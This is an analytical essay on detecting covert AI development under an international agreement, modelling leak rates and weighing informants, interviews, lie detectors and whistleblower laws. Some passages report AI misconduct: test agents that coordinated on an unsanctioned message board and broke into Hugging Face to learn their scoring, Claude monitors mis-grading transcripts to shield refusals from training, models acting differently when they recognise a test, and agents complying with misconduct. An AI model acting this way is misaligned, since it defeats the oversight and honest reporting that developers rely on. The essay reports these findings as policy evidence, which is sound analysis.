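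Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 found whistleblowing only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. A program that breaks a treaty could easily look like such a scenario to a model. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, which quotes the report, argues that AI companies should give their agents official channels for reporting misconduct, because employees may lose track of the details as AI takes over research. The essay concedes that companies have little incentive to provide these channels and could sabotage them. A covert program would have even less incentive to provide them.

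By the standard formula, using thousands of agents would make secrecy hard to keep even if each had only a small chance of leaking. If each run that turned up damning evidence had a 9 in 260 chance of a leak, twenty such runs would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred would have a 97% chance. But a state can test copies of a model in the same situation before using it, which it can't do with people. About 300,000 test runs without a leak would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, provided that the model behaved the same way in the tests as in real work.

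That condition may not hold. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then resorted to blackmail in about 7% of runs, up from zero. Rehearsals could therefore make a model look more discreet than it is.

Agents may also never notice the violation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that several models took less initiative when the simulations were made more realistic, apparently because they overlooked evidence that now appeared late and among dull material. An agent that tunes training code all day might see nothing about a treaty. Compartmentalisation would then work on agents as it did on the staff at Oak Ridge, and it would be easier because a state can decide exactly which files each agent sees.

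### Break-ins and records

An agent can also expose a program without objecting to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The attack happened outside any simulation, so it shows more strongly than the whistleblowing tests that agents can do things their developer would want to prevent.

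If agents escaped from the hospital basement in the same way, they would leave traces on computers that the cheating state didn't control. Investigators might follow those traces back to the hospital's network, or might mistake the attack for ordinary crime. A break-in would therefore give the verifier a lead but probably wouldn't be enough to expose the program. The state could reduce the risk by physically disconnecting the site from the internet, but staff would then have to carry software and data in and out, which would give them a regular excuse to leave the building with a storage drive.

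Automated research leaves a better written record than human research because agents log their instructions, code and results, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos could settle a question in conversation. Anyone who copied a week of those logs could prove what the program was doing, and a copy of the model's weights would let outsiders test what the model could do. The state could delete the logs regularly, but it needs them to check the agents' work and investigate suspected leaks. No known case involves the logs of a covert program, so this argument rests on how the systems work. However, Ding's copying and the Anthropic intrusion show that both people and agents can access a company's internal records.

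### Watching people and training agents

AI can also help an employer catch leakers. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it news stories based on leaks, and it searched for matching text to work out which employees had seen the information. The public knows about this from a single anonymous source, so the tool evidently did not deter everyone from leaking. It would be more threatening in a team of thirty, because there would be few suspects to begin with.

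The recorder case is better documented. OpenAI says it used its own models to learn about the device and identify the employee who had planted it. Older methods also helped, including camera footage of the engineer near the room. The complaint also cites his questions to a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and his prompts to a chatbot about building a recorder. Employees who plan a leak with an AI tool may therefore create evidence against themselves.

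The two cases show that companies use AI to investigate leaks after the fact. This would lower p if people kept quiet because they expected to be caught, but the cases don't show how many did.

AI monitors would also have to watch the other agents, and these monitors may not be impartial. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that this grade would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong grade in 62 to 86% of cases. When the researchers reversed the stated consequences, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. Four models from other companies gave the wrong grade in only 1 to 14% of cases, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.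 A monitor that shared an agent's objection to a covert program might likewise fail to report the agent's attempt to leak.

A state could respond by training its models to keep quiet. Companies already discourage unauthorised leaks for commercial reasons. In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality, and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking drastic action. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress against the blackmail that its models committed in earlier simulations, so training can change this sort of behaviour. A state that used a downloaded or stolen model would need people skilled enough to find and remove any unwanted tendencies its developer had left in it.

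Even without such training, agents may be more willing than people to take part in misconduct. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people were more willing to request profitable misconduct from an AI agent than from a human, and the AI agents complied more often. The table above also supports this, since many more models hid evidence than revealed it. Replacing a person with an agent therefore probably lowers the risk of a deliberate leak for a state that controls its own computers. The risk from break-ins and stolen records may rise, and nobody has measured either effect inside a secret program.

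## How much harder detection becomes

A verifier usually has to judge without direct evidence whether a state is cheating. If nobody has exposed a covert program after three years, either no program exists or its staff have kept the secret. The verifier can weigh these two explanations using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The rates in these calculations are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

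### What silence proves

Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other state is cheating, or odds of one to four. If the state is honest, the verifier will hear nothing (ignoring false informants). If it is cheating, the chance that everyone who knows about it keeps the secret is exp(−NpT). By Bayes' rule, a verifier who hears nothing multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(−NpT).

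If a secret program has 5,000 witting people and each has a probability p of 10⁻⁴ of leaking per year, the chance of no leak in three years is 22%. Three years without a leak would therefore lower the verifier's estimate of the probability of cheating from 20% to 5.3% (odds of 0.25 to 0.056). With thirty people, the chance of no leak is 99.1%, and the estimate falls to 19.9%. A thirty-person program would have to go 500 years without a leak to reassure the verifier as much as three years without a leak from a 5,000-person program.

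The table gives the probability of cheating after three silent years for other values of p. Published cases support values from less than one in a million to about 1%, so every row is possible.

| Per-person leak rate (p) per year | 5,000 people | 200 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| 10⁻³ | under 0.1% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| 10⁻² | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9.2% |

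Silence from a team of thirty is informative only in the bottom row. If p is very low, even silence from 5,000 people means little.

These figures assume that any covert program began three years ago. If it could equally well have begun at any time since then, there may have been little time for anyone to talk. Silence from 5,000 people at p = 10⁻⁴ then lowers the probability of a covert program to 11.5% instead of 5.3%.

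The verifier also doesn't know how large a program to expect. Suppose it splits its 20% evenly between a program of 5,000 people and one of thirty. After three silent years at the same p, the chance of the large program has dropped from 10% to 2.4%, while the chance of the small one has risen slightly, to 10.8%. The total is still 13%, and the small program accounts for more than four-fifths of it. The longer the silence lasts, the more the verifier's concern should shift toward small teams.

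### Finding a program without an insider

Satellites, chip records, intercepted messages, inspections and escaped AI agents can all expose a program even if no human insider talks. Let c be the combined hazard from all these other channels. If they work independently of the staff, the hazards add up:

chance of detection by time T = 1 − exp(−(Np + c)T)

Suppose c is 0.3 a year, so these channels alone would find a program after a little over three years on average. With 5,000 people and a p of 10⁻⁴, the staff add another 0.5 a year, and the chance of detection within three years is 91%. With thirty people, the staff add only 0.003 a year, and the chance falls to 60%. The next table shows how these results change with p while c stays at 0.3.

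| Per-person leak rate (p) per year | 5,000 people, three years | 30 people, three years | 30 people, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 65% | 59% | 26% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 60% | 26% |
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9% | 63% | 28% |
| 10⁻² | over 99.9% | 83% | 45% |

Shrinking the team reduces the verifier's chance of detection most when p is in the middle of this range, where it falls by 31 to 37 percentage points. At 10⁻⁵ the chance was already low, because leaks were rare even among 5,000 people. At 10⁻² a team of thirty still produces a useful number of leaks.

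Nearly all of the small team's risk comes from c in every row but the bottom one, so the results depend heavily on its value. The six nuclear programs compared earlier operated for a total of about 25 years before outsiders first found them, which gives 0.24 discoveries a year. That rate is probably too high for nuclear programs in general, because it counts only programs that someone found, and at least one of the discoveries began with a defector. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building would also be much harder to spot than a reactor. If c is only 0.05 for such a cell, the chance of detecting thirty people within three years falls from 60% to 15%.

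The history of arms control supports some pessimism about undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the systems that verified the later nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The international system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons did worse, especially before the 1990s. It repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including in Iraq, although every weapons program involved either was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

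Scher expects the same weakness in an AI agreement. He thinks the hardest problem would be secret data centres, where a state could run both experiments and the AI systems that design them. While research needs human experts as well as chips, a verifier can look for either, but once AI systems are good enough at research, he writes, "only compute is needed".

Scher nevertheless thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. At least five of the eight methods he lists for this, including interviews, lie detection and sting operations, work mainly through people. Automation would therefore weaken the methods he rates highest in the situation he considers most difficult.

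But one of his other detection methods, reviewing the code of every training run on declared chips, doesn't depend on N. A covert team with a few chips might develop a better training method and then want to use it on a large, declared cluster, where inspectors could look for methods that nobody had published or registered. AI tools could do most of the reading, and Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. The review would fail if the state expelled the inspectors first, or if its hidden chips were enough for the final training run.

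### Shorter programs and slower ones

Automation could also shorten a program. If thirty people and their AI systems finish in one year instead of three, the chance of detection falls from 60% to 26%. Shortening the program reduces the chance of detection about as much as shrinking the team does, since 5,000 people working for one year would have a 55% chance of being detected. With both changes, a program that would almost certainly have been detected will probably stay hidden.

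Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. If the verifier needs six months to confirm its evidence and respond, it has to detect a one-year program in the first six months, and the chance of that is 14%. For a three-year program with the same team, the six-month delay lowers the chance only from 60% to 53%.

However, a covert program might be slower than an open one because it has fewer chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times (Larsen 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*). If the same ratio held for the next tenfold cut, a program with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long, or twelve years to do what an open project could do in four months.

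Over twelve years, a team of thirty with a p of 10⁻⁴ has a 97% chance of being detected if c is 0.3 and a 47% chance if c is 0.05. A state could avoid the long wait by choosing a smaller goal, such as one better training method. The one-year case therefore applies mainly to programs with modest aims, or to states that have hidden a lot of hardware.

### What a state could hide under Plan A

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much hardware that might be. The estimate comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which presents Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would find nearly all existing AI chips, move them to sites that each country could inspect, and make AI research public.

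The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips, also competently, a year before the deal begins. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten mentions is just above this range.

Even these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, since the scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In the comments on Larsen's post, a reader cites 1.5 million as the median. Someone who appears to be a co-author of the plan replied that this figure is "before accounting for detection". It therefore describes what a state could set aside at the start of the deal, not what it could keep hidden for years afterwards.

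A stock that size could hardly be kept secret among only thirty people. If they were H100s, the 1.5 million chips would draw about 1,050 megawatts before cooling, fifteen times as much as a 100,000-chip site, which satellites can easily find. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so the true figure would be lower. The state could spread the chips over 1,500 sites of a thousand each, which would be much harder to detect from images and power records. But if just two people at each site knew the secret, N would be 3,000. At a p of 10⁻⁴, they would add 0.3 a year to the hazard, as much as all the other channels combined in the earlier example.

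Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training methods could allow chips scattered across many small or medium-sized sites to work as one. Because so few companies make the chips, they think verifiers should track them from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

A cheating state therefore has to choose between staying small and moving quickly. A program with thirty people and 400 chips would be hard to find but would progress slowly, while hiding a million chips would require many more people to know about the program.

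Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a state with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage over its rivals. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan for readers of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, report that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. If both claims are right, the verifier has a long time to find the program. By the combined formula, a program with 205 witting people (the middle estimate for a hidden site with 200,000 chips) would have a 96% chance of being detected over ten years if c is 0.3, and a 51% chance if c is 0.05.

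These estimates are uncertain. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have substantial uncertainty. They are also unsure how much software progress slows when researchers can't run large experiments.

### Objections to Plan A

The reader who cited the 1.5 million chips also questioned whether so much compute could be harmless. If running a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the reader assumed, the hidden chips could run more than a million simulated brains. Nobody knows how to build such a simulation, and the figure for the brain is a guess, but the general worry is reasonable because a covert project might discover a method that makes much better use of its chips. A forecast based on today's methods would then underestimate how fast the project could progress.

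The reply was that ideas spread to covert projects but chips do not. Plan A therefore lets declared compute grow but tightly limits better algorithms, so that the open projects stay ahead. The reader asked what would stop the secret project from working out the forbidden algorithms itself. This is a good objection, because a small cell would exist to do that, and the argument about thirty people suggests that a verifier might never learn of it.

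Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra declared compute "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, states could quickly use those chips for the research it had held back. Larsen takes the criticism seriously and would like someone to work out a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

But that change would make hidden chips more dangerous. If a state hid 500,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world had 200 million, it would have one for every 400 elsewhere. If the agreement reduced the declared stock to five million, the state would have one for every ten. The verifier would have fewer declared chips to worry about but would need to find much smaller covert programs.

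A covert project could also be dangerous without matching the open ones, since it might aim only at a weapon. Larsen leaves open whether the two countries should ban AI superweapons, because a ban would give an advantage to whoever broke it in secret. Astral Codex Ten warns that once dangerous AI needs only the computers of a university department, no agreement between states that distrust each other could work, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers.

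Another objection is that the evidence a verifier finds may be ambiguous. Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's AI chips if it caught the other cheating. Radar can show unmistakably that missiles are in the air, but evidence of a covert AI program might be a shortfall in a chip inventory. Someone would have to decide whether the shortfall was an accounting error or a violation while the other side disputed every step, and Plan A includes little on how the two governments would settle such a dispute.

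Suppose the channels in the combined formula produce only alarms like this, and an honest state has a 10% chance of causing one by mistake. For a verifier that starts with a 20% suspicion and expects a program of 5,000 people lasting three years, an alarm raises the probability of cheating to 69%. The probability rises to only 60% if the verifier expects thirty people for three years, and to 40% if it expects thirty people for one year. Like an informant's report, an alarm is less convincing when the suspected program is small, and a 40% probability of cheating is a weak basis for destroying another country's data centres.

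### A model from nuclear proliferation

All of these calculations treat c as constant, but the tools for hiding and for finding will both improve. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this race for nuclear weapons. They give each side a score. The hiding score covers technologies that help a state to build a bomb unseen, including AI that replaces skilled staff, and starts at 20. The finding score covers satellites, sensors and inspections, and starts at 50. The chance of detecting an attempt depends only on the gap between the two:

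chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (hiding − finding)))

The curve is very steep. The chance of detection falls from 89% when finding is five points ahead of hiding to 21% when hiding is five points ahead, and it never drops below 10%. (An earlier equation in the paper has the wrong sign, which would make detection easier as hiding improved.)

The hiding score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog try three speeds, based on doubling times of about three years, two years, and seven months. The finding score rises in steps, by five points in year three and four points in year seven, because governments tend to improve their monitoring only after a crisis. On average, one state worldwide tries to build a bomb in secret every twenty years.

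They also consider a crash program of investment in detection, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and makes the detection curve steeper. In another version, up to four times as many states attempt a bomb once hiding is far ahead of detection. The second column below follows from their equations, and the other columns give their results.

| Speed of hiding technology | Year when hiding overtakes finding | Chance of an undetected attempt within ten years | With the crash program | With more states tempted, no crash program |
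|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in three years | 6.3 | 16% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Doubles in about two years | 4.4 | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| Doubles in seven months | 1.1 | 33% | 32% | 76% |

These results depend mostly on when hiding overtakes finding. The verifier catches nearly every attempt before that date and misses about 90% of them afterwards, or 0.045 attempts a year. In the slowest case, 3.7 of the ten years remain after that date, so the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17 and the chance of at least one is 16%.

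This is also why, in the fastest case, the crash program delays the crossover by only about four months, after which hiding stays ahead of detection for the rest of the decade. Allison and Herzog conclude that if hiding technology improves that quickly, governments would gain more by restricting the technology, or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, than by buying better detectors.

The paper presents its model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and several of the model's assumptions are hard to defend. The starting scores make detection practically certain today, which is hard to reconcile with the undeclared sites that inspectors have missed. The rate of attempts is based partly on four secret programs discovered since 1991, so it leaves out any that nobody has found. The paper also reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk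 in the fastest cases, but its own formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

The model's most important omission for a covert AI program is a separate term for staff or leaks. It can represent AI replacing skilled workers only as a higher hiding score, and its chance of detection is the same whether an attempt takes one year or ten. Allison and Herzog justify the 10% minimum by arguing that monitoring always has some chance of uncovering a secret program. Leaks from a small team would not account for that minimum, because at a p of 10⁻⁴ thirty people would take 35 years to reach a 10% risk of exposure.

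## How a verifier can make one of a few insiders speak

If the other channels are weak, a verifier that wants to find a team of thirty has to raise p, the per-person leak rate. For a 50% chance of exposure within three years, p has to be about 0.77% a year with thirty people, 167 times the 0.0046% needed with 5,000. The table gives the required rate for other targets and includes the low and high counts for a small research cell (12 and 114) and the middle count for a large hidden site (205).

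| People who know | 50% chance within three years | 50% chance within one year | 90% chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9% a year | 5.8% a year | 6.4% a year |
| 30 | 0.77% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 114 | 0.20% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| 205 | 0.11% | 0.34% | 0.37% |
| 5,000 | 0.0046% | 0.014% | 0.015% |

Few known groups have leaked at a rate as high as 0.77% a year. That rate is more than eleven times the central estimate for spies among the people who knew about the atomic bomb, and nearly twice the rate for the FBI's hair analysts.

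The task is easier than that comparison suggests, because the hazard is the sum of everyone's rates, and the thirty rates can add up to the required 0.23 a year however they are spread. Twenty-nine people who would never talk, plus one with a one in five chance of talking each year, would be enough. So the verifier should look for measures that work very well on one doubtful person, even if they have no effect on the rest. Satellites, chip records and the other channels also add to the total. If they contribute 0.05 a year, the required p falls to 0.60%, and if they contribute 0.3, the verifier reaches the 50% target without any insider.

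### Paying informants

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people who volunteer original information about fraud. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant gets 10 to 30% of the money collected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

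The best evidence that payment brings in more true reports comes from an earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Large payments alone don't prove this. American law lets private citizens sue over false claims on public money and keep part of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of detected frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

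Employees spoke up about four times as often in health care, where they could be paid, as in other industries, assuming everyone else who detects fraud was equally active in both. Health care may differ in other ways, so the true effect of payment could be smaller. If payment quadrupled the central rate for atomic spies, the chance that one of thirty people talks within three years would rise from 6% to 21%, still well short of 50%.

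A verifier would also need to adapt the SEC's rules. It would have to promise informants a fixed sum, because a share of the fine is worthless if the cheating state never pays one. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who saved investigators significant time but received no payment, because the government had not collected any money when it made the award. The SEC also reduced four awards that year because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Everyone in a covert team has taken part, so the offer would have to include a full pardon.

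The cheating state could bid against the verifier. If the reward is $10 million, the state has to make silence worth $10 million to each of thirty people, or $300 million in total, while the verifier pays only the one who talks. With 5,000 people the state would need $50 billion, so it can buy a small team's loyalty for much less, and threats would cost it even less than that.

A promise of money also has to stay credible for years. SEC whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. An engineer deciding whether to risk her life would want the money already in an account from which no later government could take it back.

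Some people will speak at a financial loss. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. The amount he risked was more than the average SEC whistleblower award in 2025, about $1.25 million. Someone who already thinks a covert program is dangerous may need safety more than a reward.

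### Getting the family out

Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The guarantee matters because a state can punish relatives who stay behind, and because leaving the country does not always protect the informant. Israeli agents abducted Mordechai Vanunu in Rome a few days before the *Sunday Times* published his account of Dimona, and he spent 18 years in prison.

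Asylum is only useful to people who can reach it. A state can quietly forbid a team of thirty to travel, and it can staff the team with people who have parents and children at home. If it banned 5,000 researchers from travelling, their absence from conferences would alert the verifier. Even without a ban, a whole family going abroad together would worry a small team's security officers. The offer is therefore most likely to work on people outside the core team, such as a chip smuggler or a retired official, who can travel without attracting attention.

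### A room where nobody is listening

An insider who wants to talk also needs a way to contact the verifier. The usual tools for private communication online work only if the user's own computer is secure and no camera is pointed at the screen. Baker and colleagues conclude that staff under heavy surveillance need to meet the verifier in person.

In their scheme, the inspected state regularly sends relevant employees to a building near their workplace that the verifier has physically secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit does not give an informant away. Each employee can also read what the state has declared about her own work on a computer that the state has loaded with the documents. Representatives of both sides supervise but cannot see the screen or the keyboard. She can then report a discrepancy, such as declared training code that isn't the code she wrote,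 even if she has never heard of a covert program. The two sides agree in advance on the questions the verifier may ask, which limits the theft of commercial secrets.

If every employee has to visit the verifier, a visit is not suspicious. This matters because contact with outsiders can get people fired. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, reports that the three dispute the accusation and say they stayed within the scope of their jobs.

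If the verifier interviewed all thirty members of a covert team every three months, each would need only a 0.19% chance of revealing the work per interview to reach the required rate. But a state would never send them to be interviewed. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organisation as the ways to evade a whistleblower scheme. Regular interviews stop a state from blocking employees' messages to the verifier, but only for employees the verifier knows about.

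Baker and colleagues propose checking the list of employees against publications, social media and the number of staff a job normally takes. This could reveal that a company had left forty engineers off its list, but not that a separate cell was using AI agents in place of engineers. The verifier's best chance of learning about such a cell may come while the state is assembling it. If a dozen good researchers leave a declared laboratory for vague government jobs, their former colleagues will still be making visits and can mention the departures.

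### Signatures

A verifier could also ask staff to sign a denial. Scher describes a rule requiring a laboratory to regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no banned research is active or planned. The rule is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying.

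If signatures are required, people who would otherwise stay silent about a violation have to lie in writing to hide it. Some of them might refuse to sign, and a refusal would be a reason to investigate. This could work at a company where one division is breaking the rules and the others have doubts. Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. The thirty people would not be asked to sign, and the five who did sign would not be lying, because they would know nothing. If the state did need false signatures, it would also be responsible for prosecuting the signers.

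Orders from leaders might help slightly more. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher would like world leaders to declare, similarly, that covert AI development is a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. A leader who has approved a covert program could make the same declaration, but a wavering engineer could still quote it, and her superiors would have to explain why it did not apply.

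### Lie detectors

Interviews are an established part of arms control. The treaty banning chemical weapons gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but if that government is cheating, having its official in the room would frighten the person the verifier most wants to hear from. If that person does not speak up, the verifier has to judge whether people are lying.

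In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council examined the polygraph, which records signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating. It gave an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail. Adjusting the test to reduce that number to about 40 lets eight of the ten spies pass.

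Newer methods look better in the laboratory. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy from their gaze, head position and tiny facial movements. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it misjudged only 2% of liars and 2% of honest people there, it would flag about 200 innocent people among the same 10,000 employees, along with nearly all ten insiders. In an honest state, about 200 employees would also fail, and that number would typically vary by about 14 through chance. A verifier could therefore learn almost nothing from the total about whether the state was cheating.

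A second test would clear most of the 200 if its errors were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who was nervous during the first test would still be nervous during the second. Investigators could still use failures to decide where to look, and Scher thinks even unreliable signals could be useful for this. All of this depends on the insiders being among the people tested.

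The same technology would help the cheating state more than the verifier. A state that tested its thirty insiders every month with the 98% method would average 0.6 false alarms a round, which its security officers could easily investigate. They know whom to test, and they can ask directly whether anyone has spoken to a foreigner. Better lie detection could therefore lower p. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because of its potential for abuse.

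### Recruiting someone who knows

Intelligence services can approach insiders instead of waiting for them to come forward. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in the CIA's journal that human sources will matter more as AI spreads. AI makes satellite analysis and interception affordable for everyone, so these methods give less of an advantage over rivals. It also makes deception easier. A state could hide its important phone calls among ten times as many convincing fakes, and a human source could tell an eavesdropper which ones were real. Human sources can also describe leaders' intentions and read computers that aren't connected to any network.

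Mulligan concedes that human intelligence as a whole loses value if fewer people have access to secrets. His argument is about the value of one more source, not how easy that source is to find. In a team of thirty, a single recruit could expose the whole team, so she would be worth far more than a recruit from a team of 5,000, but there are fewer people to approach.

He also thinks people who work on AI have unusual motives, because many are torn about their work and some consider rivalry between countries trivial next to the danger AI could pose to everyone. For them, he suggests a pitch about who will develop AI carefully. A verifier would have a simpler pitch, that the covert program breaks an agreement meant to reduce the danger. That might appeal to the people whom screening for greed or disloyalty would miss.

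Surveillance is the main obstacle. Mulligan describes cameras with facial recognition, drones that follow suspected officers into buildings, and software that treats every passer-by as a possible contact. He is somewhat reassured that scores of people in any city drop paper cups on the ground every day, and a security service cannot check them all for memory cards. But it can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. A state with thirty insiders can treat all of them as suspects all the time, whereas watching 5,000 that closely would need a large security force, whose members might learn the secret.

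The state is more exposed to detection while it is still hiring. Scher proposes sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project, to catch researchers willing to join, or as customers, to catch people willing to sell or rent chips. If stings were common, a scientist who got a real offer could not be sure it was real, so reporting it would be the safe choice.

Suppose the state approaches forty people to fill thirty places, and each has a 1% chance of reporting the approach to someone who tells the verifier. The chance of at least one report before any work begins is 33%. The state can lower this chance by describing the job vaguely or by recruiting only people already in its secret services. The ten who decline don't appear in the team's headcount, but they may know enough to start an investigation.

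### Laws that protect AI staff

Most American whistleblower law covers people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no lawbreaking. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects warnings about some of these risks, though Sayidali and colleagues note that it sets a high threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law protects.

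Congress has been considering broader protection. In May 2025 six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In June 2026 two of the senators proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also has a section against retaliation, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All were still proposals when Sayidali and her co-authors wrote in August 2026.

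The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in force. A secret government program would probably fall under both exceptions.

These laws are useful if a company is cheating without its government's knowledge, because the government wants to find out, its courts can order the company to compensate an employee it has fired, and an inspector can visit the next day. Permanent inspectors would make reporting even easier. The United States has stationed them at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and California proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories in November 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

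The same laws do very little for insiders in a state's own program. They protect employees from losing their jobs, but an engineer who told foreign inspectors about the hospital basement would worry more about being charged with espionage, and she would be tried in a court run by the government that hid the chips. An agreement could require each state to legalize reporting to the verifier, which might give staff some courage. But a state willing to break the agreement could also break that promise and prosecute her in a closed courtroom.

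### False reports and the abuse of monitoring

Every measure that makes reporting a violation easier or more profitable will also attract people with nothing to report. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people. The SEC permanently barred five others from the program after they repeatedly filed frivolous award claims.

A larger reward also makes each report more believable only if true reports increase by a larger proportion than false ones. In the earlier example, a report about a very small program raised the verifier's estimate of cheating from 10% to about 13%. If a reward tripled the chances of both a genuine informant and a false one, a report would still raise the estimate to only about 13%, and the verifier would have three times as many reports to check. AI makes the balance worse because a fabricator can now use it to produce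 a consistent life story, documents and photographs, as Mulligan warns. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, which should discourage liars who only want money.

It would not discourage the cheating state, which could send false informants of its own (intelligence officers call them dangles). If they led inspectors to ten hospitals that had only ordinary equipment, the state could present the eleventh request as harassment. The verifier therefore needs a right to inspect that doesn't run out after a few mistaken inspections. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever requested one. Scher's alternative is an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, who would decide whether a tip justified a search.

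Some measures harm innocent people more than others. A reporting channel does little harm to those who never use it. Interviews, lie detectors and software that monitors researchers' computers affect everyone on the list of possible insiders, and Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. If AI systems can do the work, that list is also no longer limited to AI experts. To be sure of questioning the thirty people in the hospital case, a verifier would have to question officials, security officers and building managers across the country, and no state is likely to agree to that.
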